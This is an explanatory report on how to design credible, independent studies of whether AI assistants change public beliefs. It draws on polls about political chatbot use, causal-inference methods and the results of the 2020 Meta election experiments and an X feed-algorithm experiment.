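# Designing credible independent studies of AI assistants' effects on public beliefs

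## What does it mean to measure an AI assistant's effect on public beliefs?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, are general-purpose chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them about politics, health and public affairs, and researchers want to know whether the answers change what people believe. The companies that sell the assistants hold most of the records that would help. Researchers therefore have to work out how to estimate an effect on beliefs and how to do so without relying on the company whose product they are studying.

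NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes an ordinary case. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He wrote that he was "left" on immigration and wanted to touch on it. ChatGPT answered that Senator Shelley Moore Capito had supported, among other things, the Laken Riley Act, a 2025 law requiring the detention of some immigrants accused of theft and certain other crimes. About her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, it offered little, on the ground that less detailed material was available. Suppose Johnson had gone on to ask whether the Act was a good law, and had come away liking it less. Someone who then said that ChatGPT was changing public opinion on the Act would be running together four questions:

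1. What does the assistant say about the Act?
2. Does one conversation move the person who has it?
3. Do months of ordinary use move the people who use assistants?
4. Does the public as a whole come to believe something different?

Researchers can study the first without recruiting participants, using an audit, in which they send an assistant controlled questions and analyse the answers. Audits are difficult, however. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that answers change from week to week, often vanish once the user closes the page, pass through filters and other software around the model, and depend on what the assistant has stored about the user. Johnson had seen some of this when, as he recalled, ChatGPT declined to help after he raised politics on an earlier occasion. Even a thorough audit does not measure effects on beliefs,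 since readers may be unmoved by a slanted answer or persuaded by a scrupulously accurate one.

Answering the second question requires participants. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports trials in which 2,858 people researched political topics, including immigration, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Their knowledge improved about equally with both. This finding applies to short sessions on topics the researchers set, and the Institute leaves long-term effects to future work.

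In ordinary use, the user picks the topics and may never raise politics. The assistant may remember earlier chats, and time spent with it may replace time with a newspaper, a search engine or a well-informed relative. The effect of one conversation could fade within days, or many small effects could add up, so researchers can't estimate the effect of ordinary use by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations.

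Researchers also can't infer the fourth from the third alone. If assistants raised opposition to the Act by 5 percentage points among the people who consult them on politics, and one adult in five did so, opposition in the whole public would rise by 1 point, provided nothing else changed. But users talk to their neighbours, and campaigns may start writing for assistants as they now write for search engines. Effects on different users can also cancel out in the average. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might reinforce the way a user already leans, leaving the user more confident but no better informed. If that happened on both sides of the immigration debate, average opinion would stay the same while the public grew more divided.

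### How many people ask assistants about politics

The arithmetic above depends on how many people use assistants this way, and estimates of that number depend heavily on how pollsters ask. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) has the most recent American figures, from a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers 1,000 adults in April, and Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) covers registered voters in May. Metaxa and Engler cite two further polls.

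| Source | What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labow | Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| Labow | Have used or plan to use AI to decide who to vote for | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Ever use AI chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Metaxa and Engler, March poll | Use AI to get the news at least occasionally | 46% |
| Metaxa and Engler, March poll | Have used AI to understand politics at least rarely | 39% |
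| Metaxa and Engler, February poll of voters | Very or somewhat likely to use AI chatbots to learn about candidates or elections | 39% |
| Caucus AI | Likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Verasight | Never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 56% |

Two polls a month apart put the share of Americans getting news this way at 13 and at 46 percent. Part of the gap is probably due to the word "AI", which includes the machine-written summaries at the top of search results. Six in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read those summaries, and another tenth were not sure. The gap between 39 and 15 percent for learning about candidates is harder to explain, because the questions were worded so similarly. The samples differ, and both figures record what people expect to do, which poorly predicts what they will do. Pew's figure for adults who use chatbots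 at all rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, but Pew changed the question in between, so trends need the same caution.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10 percent across the countries surveyed, up from 7 percent a year before. Only 1 percent call AI their main source of news. Press Gazette (2026), a trade publication for journalists, notes that the rise did not occur in the UK or the US. The AI Security Institute estimated that 13 percent of eligible UK voters used chatbots to look for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election.

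Counting only election questions may also miss most political conversations with AI assistants. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies the political conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. About 18.7 percent of them concern policy and legislation, and a similar share concern government services, while only 4.8 percent concern elections and voting. A person who asks how a new immigration rule affects his wife's visa is learning about policy, but he may well tell a pollster that he never uses AI for politics.

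### Why users and non-users cannot simply be compared

Comparing the beliefs of people who use AI with those of people who don't cannot, by itself, show whether using AI changed anyone's beliefs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 54 percent of adults who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. This 25-point difference could arise because using AI makes people think better of it, or because people who think badly of it avoid using it.

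People who use AI assistants can differ substantially in their opinions from people who don't, even if assistants have no effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, suppose assistants don't affect anyone's opinion of an immigration bill. Half of the adults follow politics closely, and 70 percent of them support the bill, compared with 40 percent of the other half. Suppose also that 400 of the 500 close followers use an assistant, but only 100 of the 500 others do. If users and non-users within each half support the bill at the same rate, 64 percent of all users support it, compared with 46 percent of non-users.

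- Of the 500 users, 280 close followers and 40 others support the bill, which makes 320, or 64 percent.
- Of the 500 non-users, 70 close followers and 160 others support it, which makes 230, or 46 percent.

The assistant appears to have raised support by 18 points. The assumption about who uses assistants is exaggerated but has some basis. The Reuters Institute found that 19 percent of people extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7 percent of those not very interested.

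A careful analyst would compare close followers only with other close followers, and in this example the gap would disappear. This method works if the analyst has measured everything that influences both AI use and opinion, which no one can confirm. Surveying people twice does not solve the problem either. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, the gap between non-users and heavy users was 12 points in February and March and had doubled by the summer, while opinion in the full sample hardly changed. But the Center regrouped people in each survey by their use in the past month, and the number of non-users grew from 195 to 253. If pessimists stopped using AI between the two surveys, the gap would widen even if no one changed their mind.

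Randomisation deals with this by taking the choice away from the participants. If a researcher splits the same 1,000 adults by coin flip, each half will contain about 250 close followers and 250 others, and support will stand near 55 percent in both. The halves will also differ only by chance in age, temper, religion and every other trait, including those the researcher never thought to ask about. If one half then gets an assistant and the other does not, a later difference in opinion must come from the assistant or from chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference to expect from chance alone.

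### What an experiment estimates

Before randomising, the researcher has to define the estimand, which is the exact quantity the experiment is meant to estimate. The definition should specify whose beliefs are measured, what those people are exposed to, what that exposure is compared with, and how long it lasts before beliefs are measured. "The effect of ChatGPT on opinion about the Laken Riley Act" leaves most of these open. A complete estimand would be "the average change in support for the Act among American adults who already use ChatGPT, after three months of normal use, compared with three months without it." Comparing ChatGPT with a search engine instead may change the result, and even its sign.

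People do not always follow their random assignment. Suppose a researcher offers a free subscription to 500 of 1,000 people, chosen at random. Of those 500, 300 use it, while 50 of the other 500 start using an assistant on their own. Comparing users with non-users would reintroduce the selection bias that random assignment removed. The intention-to-treat effect instead compares everyone who was offered the subscription with everyone who was not, whether or not they used an assistant. If using an assistant shifts each user's beliefs by 10 points, the intention-to-treat effect is 10 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 5 points. This is the effect of offering the subscription, and it understates the effect of using an assistant.

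Studies measure opinions on different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (s.d.), the typical spread of answers across people. If ratings of the Act from 0 to 100 have an s.d. of 25, an effect of 0.1 s.d. is 2.5 points. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, the s.d. is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 s.d. is a net change of 5 people in every 100.

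Chance affects every estimate, and a 95 percent confidence interval shows by how much. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose by 11.8 points, with an interval from 6.9 to 16.6. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact fell by 2.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 7.2 to a rise of 2.4. The second estimate is a null result, meaning that it cannot be distinguished from zero. Opinion may still have changed, since a fall of 7 points also fits the data.

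Before a study begins, researchers should calculate its minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a study of its size would detect with a stated probability, usually 80 percent. For two equal groups of *n* people, measured once, it is roughly 2.8 × √(2/*n*) in s.d. units. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95 percent interval, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance.) With 1,000 people in each group, the minimum detectable effect is 0.125 s.d., or about 6 points on the evenly split yes-or-no question. With 10,000, it is 0.04 s.d., or 2 points. Halving the minimum detectable effect requires four times as many people.

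Spillover is the effect of one person's exposure on someone else. If Johnson is in the group with an assistant and repeats what he learned to a neighbour in the group without one, the neighbour's beliefs may move too. Suppose users' beliefs move by 4 points and those of the people around them in the other group move by 1. The measured difference between the groups will be 3 points, and an estimate of the effect on the public based on that figure will be too low. Even a perfectly run trial of the third question can therefore give a wrong answer to the fourth.

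### Independence and credibility

A study can be independent in at least five ways, and a reader can check each separately. The first is who chose the question. A company may welcome a study of its assistant's accuracy and turn down one on persuasion, and only a record of the refused proposals would reveal this. The second is who paid, counting computing credits and free access as well as grants. The third is who holds the data, and whether anyone else can repeat the extraction from the raw records. The fourth is who ran the analysis. The fifth is who decides on publication, which usually depends on whether a contract lets the company delay or veto a paper.

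The answers need not agree. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral. In that kind of monitoring, one company fills all five roles and studies the assistant's answers, the first of the four questions. University researchers who audit ChatGPT from outside can fill all five roles themselves, but OpenAI can still change the product during the study. Researchers can also have one kind of access without another. *Open Platform Field Experiments*, by Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), separates the difficulty of changing a social media system from the difficulties of observing it and of knowing how it works. A team could receive a complete data file and still not know which other experiments the company was running on the same users.

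Independence is different from credibility, which is how good the reasons are for believing the estimate. Professors with no ties to any company, funded by their own university, could compare users with non-users and report the spurious 18 points from the example above. A company's own staff, with no independence, could randomise access among a million users, register the analysis plan beforehand, release the code and get the right answer. But outsiders could not tell whether the company had published its results selectively. If it ran twenty such experiments and published only the five that found no effect, the public record would be misleading even if each of the five were sound. Researchers who are independent of companies may also have ties to other interested parties. The AI Security Institute, for example, belongs to a government, and governments have their own stake in how voters inform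 themselves.

Social media is the closest precedent for AI assistants. A few private companies reached enormous audiences with personalised products that they changed at will, and they held the data. Some collaborated with academics, most famously in Meta's experiments around the 2020 US election, but Condom-Tibau and colleagues judge such collaborations to have been rare, ad hoc and highly selective. Metaxa and Engler conclude from two decades of experience with social media that researchers cannot count on companies to supply what they need, and they expect AI companies to face much the same incentives. The content is different, however. A social media feed mostly arranges posts that other people wrote, and outsiders can often find those posts and count who shared them. An assistant generates its own text, in private, for one person. Johnson may be the only person who read ChatGPT's answer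 to him about the Laken Riley Act. Experimenters also cannot study an assistant's influence by reordering a feed, because the exposure is the text itself, which differs from user to user.

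## What did the 2020 experiments with Meta do, and what did they find?

Most of the 2020 experiments with Meta reordered a feed or removed some of its content. They were part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a collaboration between 17 outside academics and researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. The team chose to study political polarization, political participation, knowledge and misperceptions, and trust in democratic institutions (Reissman, *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*). When the first four papers came out in July 2023, Meta's president of global affairs said there would be 16 in all (Clegg, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*). New ones were still appearing in the summer of 2026. Meta paid for the work and the academics had final say over the analysis, under terms that a later section examines.

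### The shared set-up

To recruit participants, Meta placed a survey invitation at the top of the feeds of a random sample of American adults who had logged in within the past month. The invitations ran from August 31 to September 12, 2020. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports that of the 14,643,120 people invited on Facebook, 988,247 clicked, 193,880 consented and 75,276 (about one in two hundred of those invited) finished the opening survey. The experiments that altered feeds or advertising drew on this pool, while the experiment that paid people to leave the platforms recruited its own participants.

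Volunteers of this kind differ from other users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 percent of participants had a college degree, that 54 percent were Democrats or leaned that way, and that participants used Facebook more than users in general. The researchers corrected for these differences with weights, which count the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. The feed experiments therefore yield two estimates, one for the people who took part and another, usually less precise, for the platform's users in general. Weights can correct only for measured traits, and willingness to join a study with Meta is hard to measure in people who ignored the invitation.

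All participants gave informed consent, which covered access to their platform activity. In the feed and advertising experiments, participants knew the study might change what they saw, but not what the change was or whether they were getting it. The researchers wrote a stopping rule, modelled on those of clinical trials, that would have ended a treatment early if it affected people's welfare much more than expected.

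Participants in the feed experiments could answer up to five surveys: two in the weeks before September 24, one in October, one in the two weeks after the election and one in December. The feed changes ran from September 24 to December 23, so people answered the post-election surveys while their feeds were still altered. Meta linked the answers to its logs of what each person had seen and clicked, whereas outside researchers usually have to ask people what they remember seeing. Some participants also let software record which other apps and news sites they used. For the advertising and deactivation experiments, the researchers matched people to state voting records and to campaign donation records.

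The teams registered their outcomes and methods of analysis before they had the data. If a researcher tests 20 outcomes at the 5 percent level and the treatment affects none of them, on average one will still look significant. The teams therefore adjusted their results to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings that count as significant. On Facebook, they randomised people to one of several treatments or to a common control group. This design requires fewer participants, but if the control group happened to be unusual, the error would affect every comparison.

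### What people saw before anyone intervened

The team also used the logs to describe the ordinary feeds of the 231 million American adults who used Facebook each month. A classifier inside Facebook estimated each user's political leaning, and the researchers scored each page or group by the average leaning of its audience. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median user got 50.4 percent of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 percent from those on the other side. Only 20.6 percent of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Posts about politics made up only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, and news 6.7 percent.

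Audiences for political news were more sharply divided. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises a study led by Sandra González-Bailón, which covered 208 million users and about 640,000 political news links from September 2020 to the end of January 2021. For each link, the researchers compared the people who could have seen it, those who did see it and those who clicked on it or reacted to it. Liberals and conservatives were further apart at each step. Among people who saw a given site's news, the audience around the average conservative was about 35 percentage points more conservative than the audience around the average liberal. Pages and groups separated people more than friends did. Many more sites and links had almost wholly conservative audiences than almost wholly liberal ones, and most sources of misinformation were among those with conservative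 audiences. Since people choose their pages and the algorithm learns from what they click, these data can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' own choices, and they don't show whether either changed anyone's mind.

Another descriptive paper from the project, published in 2024, found that posts rated as misinformation travelled through longer chains of resharing than other posts but spread more slowly. Views of the most widely shared misinformation posts fell to almost nothing in the two weeks before the election, when Meta's emergency measures were in force. The *US 2020 Election Study* page of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) lists a 2026 paper by Ruth Appel, Young Mie Kim and colleagues on 49 deceptive networks, groups of accounts that coordinated under false identities. The networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15 percent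 of active American adults on the platform, and three of them accounted for over 70 percent of the people reached.

### Four changes to the feed

In the best-known experiment, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of a random group of Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms, and some of that time went to competitors. Iyer reports that over the whole study, their use rose by 2.19 hours (36 percent) on TikTok and 5.63 hours (20 percent) on YouTube.

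The content changed too. On Facebook, exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Like-minded sources supplied 48.1 percent of the feed, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group, and sources from the other side supplied 18.7 percent, compared with 20.7 percent. More of the feed came from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. These changes produced no significant difference in political knowledge, issue polarization (how closely people's opinions follow their party's) or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one).

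The algorithm still indirectly affected people with the chronological feed. It ranked their friends' feeds, and what those friends shared depended partly on what it had shown them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one person leaving the algorithm while everyone else stays. The effect could be different if a whole country switched to chronological feeds.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes a companion experiment that tested a narrower change, removing all reshared posts from the treatment group's Facebook feeds for three months. According to Iyer, the share of the feed that came from friends fell by 10 percentage points, while the share from groups rose by 8 and the share from pages by 2. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. The control group spent 73 percent more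 time on Facebook each day than the average American user and the treatment group 64 percent more, so removing reshares cut time on the platform by only about 5 percent.

Again the researchers detected no change in polarization, but people who saw no reshares knew less about recent news. This drop is clear among participants but uncertain for Facebook users in general. It probably happened because removing reshares removed ordinary news as well as dubious news.

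Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber idea directly, with 23,377 Facebook users. Facebook pushed down all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups in the treatment group's feeds, including nonpolitical posts. The researchers used the strongest setting that left no one with a nearly empty feed. On a typical day, the average control participant saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, and the average treated participant saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. The treatment did not significantly change time spent on Facebook.

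| Share of feed | Control group | Treatment group | Difference in s.d. (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% | −0.77 (−0.80 to −0.75) |
| Sources from the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% | +0.43 (0.40 to 0.46) |
| Sources that were neither | 25.6% | 35.9% | +0.68 (0.65 to 0.71) |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% | −0.15 (−0.18 to −0.13) |
| Repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% | −0.10 (−0.13 to −0.08) |

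Posts from the other side filled less than half of the freed space. People also compensated a little for the change. They were more likely than the control group to comment on or reshare the like-minded posts they did see, by 0.13 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.17).

The researchers had registered eight main attitude outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and beliefs about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimates lie within 0.03 s.d. of zero. The eighth, for how well people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, is 0.056 s.d., with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111, and was not significant after correction. If anything, people who saw fewer like-minded posts became slightly more consistent partisans, which is the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would predict. Nyhan and colleagues rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on any of the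 eight outcomes. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with little political knowledge or very one-sided feeds, and none of the 272 estimates was significant.

This experiment could detect small effects. For two groups of about 11,700 people, the formula in the previous section gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.037 s.d. The paper reports 0.019 for affective polarization among the participants, probably because the analysis also used participants' answers from before the treatment began. The experiment's one mishap was a technical fault that let more like-minded posts back into the treated feeds on November 2 and 3, the day before the election and election day. A more basic limit is that, for ethical reasons, the team only reduced like-minded content. They point out that increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them.

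Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues published the most recent feed experiment, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, in July 2026. They showed people on both platforms about 70 percent less content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation, and found no measurable effects on any of the many preregistered outcomes.

Most people saw little untrustworthy content that the treatment could remove. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, puts such content at 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1 percent on Instagram. At 267 posts a day, 1.1 percent is about three posts, and the treatment would have removed two, so a null result for the median user is unsurprising. But about 53 million Facebook accounts, 23 percent of the total, received nearly 80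 percent of this content. For the most exposed 2.5 percent, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60 percent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also found no effect among participants with high exposure before the experiment, which is more informative, although the heaviest consumers of misinformation may also be the least inclined to accept an invitation from Meta.

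### Removing political advertising

Allcott and colleagues published the advertising experiment in March 2026. It covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, about three quarters of whom completed the survey after the election. From September 24 to November 3, Meta replaced all political ads in the treatment group's feeds with other ads. On Facebook, another group lost only "list-targeted" ads, which campaigns aim at people using their own data, such as a list of past donors. The team had planned to continue into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped running political ads from November 4.

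Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week, but the median was 9.1, and the top 1 percent saw 175 or more. On Instagram the average was 6.2. Allcott and colleagues class only 26 percent of the presidential ads on Facebook as persuasion and 46 percent as requests for donations. Both parties showed their ads mainly to their own supporters.

Removing them had no significant effect on any of the nine main outcomes. The 95 percent intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 s.d. on knowledge, both kinds of polarization, political participation and the perceived legitimacy of the election, and larger than 0.024 s.d. on how favourably people viewed Trump. The paper gives the limit for turnout as "0.0069 percentage points", probably a slip for 0.69 points, since the study's calculations were based on detecting a turnout effect of about 1.5 points.

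Two estimates were significant before correction. Facebook users who saw no political ads engaged slightly more with other political content, by 0.02 s.d., and those who lost only list-targeted ads shifted towards Trump by 0.027 on a scale from −1 for a Biden vote to 1 for a Trump vote. The shift towards Trump is hard to believe, because removing all political ads, including the list-targeted ones, produced no such shift, and people's opinion of Trump did not change.

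Campaigns may still have spent their money well. Allcott and colleagues calculate from the same intervals that $1,000 of additional presidential advertising yielded at most 30 net votes. An earlier study estimated that television advertising yielded about 6 votes per $1,000. Facebook ads could have been several times as effective per dollar as television ads, and the experiment would still have produced a null result, because each person saw so few of the Facebook ads.

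### Leaving the platform

The largest change in exposure came from paying people to stay off the platforms. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to give it up for money. The researchers randomly chose 27 percent to receive $150 for staying away for the six weeks before the election. The others, the control group, received $25 for staying away for one week. Because everyone left for at least a week, the groups differed mainly in the length of the break and the payment. This reduced the risk that people would drop out of one group more than the other or adjust their answers to suit the researchers. After the control group returned, five weeks remained for the comparison.

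Some people in the treatment group returned to the platform early. Before the experiment, about 90 percent of participants used the platform on a given day, and during the five weeks 15 to 20 percent of the treatment group still did, so the payment cut daily use by roughly 83 percent. Allcott and colleagues adjust for this by, in effect, dividing the intention-to-treat effect by 0.83, so an average difference of 0.083 s.d. between the groups becomes an effect of 0.1 s.d. for a person who stays away completely. The result applies to people who would leave for $150, who may care less about Facebook than other users do.

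Facebook users in the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the mobile app. People who left Facebook spent roughly 8 more minutes a day on other social media, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more on news apps. They didn't make up for the lost news elsewhere. They reported getting political information from television, radio, news sites and other outside sources about one time fewer per week than the control group's average of 26, possibly because they had been reaching some of those outlets through Facebook.

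As a result, people who left Facebook knew less about the news. Their scores for telling real recent events from invented ones fell by 0.098 s.d., nearly a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. Fewer of them knew, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. But they may have become better at rejecting misinformation. Their scores for telling true statements from false ones in circulation rose by 0.042 s.d., which was not significant after correction, and fewer of them believed that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Allcott and colleagues' main outcome was an index that combined these two scores with one for knowledge of the candidates' positions. It fell by only 0.033 s.d. (−0.069 to 0.003) because the changes partly cancelled out, so a reader who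 looked only at the index would conclude that Facebook had no effect on what people knew.

Political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 among those who left Instagram. Both effects were statistically significant and came mainly from online activities, such as posting about politics and signing petitions. Part of the drop is almost automatic, since people who are off Facebook can't post on it. Turnout did not change significantly, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

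The effects on attitudes were small:

- Affective polarization fell by 0.031 s.d. without Facebook (−0.062 to 0.000) and by 0.030 s.d. without Instagram (−0.064 to 0.003). Neither is significant after correction. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 s.d. a year since 1978, so the estimates, if real, would amount to a year and a half of that trend.
- Issue polarization and the perceived legitimacy of the election did not change significantly, and the intervals exclude effects beyond 0.04 s.d. Among heavy Facebook users, however, access to the platform did lower perceived legitimacy.
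- Self-reported votes moved away from Trump by 0.026 on the scale from −1 to 1 among people who left Facebook (−0.046 to −0.005), which narrowly missed the registered threshold after correction.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) also reports that people who left Facebook felt slightly better, with an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations, which was not significant after correction. The Facebook treatment group still used the platform less after the payments ended, spending 23 percent less time on it than the control group through late December.

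### Exposure and attitudes compared

| Intervention | Change in exposure | Change in knowledge, attitudes and participation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest posts first, 3 months, both platforms | Less time on the platforms; on Facebook, untrustworthy content up by more than two thirds and uncivil content down by almost half | No significant change in polarization or knowledge |
| No reshared posts, 3 months, Facebook | Much less political news; friends' share of the feed down 10 points | No detectable change in polarization; less news knowledge among participants |
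| Fewer like-minded posts, 3 months, Facebook | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% | No significant change in eight attitudes; effects of 0.12 s.d. or more ruled out |
| Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources, 3 months, both platforms | Down by about 70% | No measurable change |
| No political ads, 6 weeks, both platforms | Down to zero, from 23 a week on Facebook and 6.2 on Instagram | No significant change; effects above 0.043 s.d. ruled out for knowledge, polarization, legitimacy and participation |
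| Paid deactivation, 5 weeks longer than the control group, both platforms | Daily use down by about 83% | Facebook: news knowledge down 0.098 s.d. and participation down 0.167 s.d. Instagram: participation down 0.090 s.d. No significant change in polarization or turnout on either |

Large changes in what people saw had no significant effect on their attitudes. Exposure to untrustworthy content on Facebook rose by more than two thirds in one experiment and fell by 70 percent in another. The experiments did affect how long people stayed on the platform, what they clicked on, whether they posted about politics, and which recent events they had heard of. People knew less about the news when they stopped seeing reshares or stopped using Facebook altogether, and both changes removed a source of news.

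## What have experiments run without a platform's cooperation found?

Researchers working without a platform's cooperation have no access to its servers, so they pay users to change a setting, alter the feed inside the user's browser, or build a feed or a whole platform of their own. Some of these experiments have detected small shifts in political attitudes where the Meta teams detected none, though with smaller samples than Meta's.

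### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X offered users two feeds. "For you" used an algorithm to rank posts and included some from accounts the user didn't follow, while "Following" showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run two experiments at once, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. X had no part in the study, which the Swiss National Science Foundation funded.

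The polling company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its American panel and kept those who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 people completed a first survey, during which YouGov's software randomly assigned each of them to X's algorithmic feed, which was the default, or its chronological feed. Each was offered $2.50 to keep to that feed and return for a second survey about seven weeks later, and 4,965 returned. Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people had used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 had used the chronological one. About half of each group had to switch. The effect of turning the algorithm on is the difference between those who switched and those who stayed among the original chronological users, and the effect of turning it off is the same comparison among the original algorithmic users.

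Without X's logs, the researchers could not track which feed people used over the seven weeks. When asked, 85 percent of participants said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers also paid volunteers to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting and recorded which setting was active. Among the people who ran it, 89 percent were on the assigned feed. The extension captured only a single moment, when participants knew they were being observed, so compliance over the summer may have been lower. Participants also knew which feed they had, although nobody told them what the researchers expected to find.

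The table gives intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers on the policy and news questions mean more conservative answers.

| Outcome | Switching on (95% interval) | Switching off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | 0.140 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.035 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable | 0.083 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.000 |
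| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.007 |
| Index of all policy and news questions | 0.124 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 (not significant) | 0.002 |

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off is significant. Compared with people who stayed with the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the investigations of Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party identification and their feelings about the other side did not change. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too rigid to change over a short period, while opinions about current events are easier to change. The 2020 experiments with Meta focused on the more rigid kind of outcome.

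### Is the difference between switching on and switching off real?

Finding a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another does not show that the effects differ, because the second group may be too small for its effect to reach significance. But here the null result comes from the group that is three times as large, and readers can compare the two estimates directly.

If the algorithm's effect were fully reversible and the same for everyone, switching it off would move the policy and news index by −0.124 standard deviations. The estimate is 0.017. Its published P value implies a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.023, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 and excludes −0.124. The estimate for switching the algorithm on is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.043. Taking both errors into account,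 the difference between the estimated and predicted effects of switching off is 0.017 + 0.124 = 0.141, with a standard error of √(0.043² + 0.023²), or 0.049, and a 95 percent interval of about 0.05 to 0.24. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

The size of the switching-on effect is much less certain. With a standard error of 0.043, an estimate must reach about 0.085 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, this experiment would usually have missed it, and any estimate large enough to detect it would have overstated it. The sample size was based on the budget rather than on a calculation of the minimum detectable effect.

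The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups, because the experiment randomised people's feeds within each group but not which group they started in. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen to leave X's default. They were slightly older than the others, more of them had a college education (63 percent against 56), and they used X more often and more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues re-weighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They also used these traits to predict which feed each person would have chosen, and the prediction did not explain who responded to the algorithm. But they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could influence both the choice of feed and the response to it.

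The same history makes it hard to interpret the result as the effect of first exposure to the algorithm, because X had ranked feeds since 2016 and people who had actively opted out of the default ranked feed had probably seen it before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán says that the study covers people who already used X regularly and gives no information about newcomers.

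### Did people keep following the accounts they had found?

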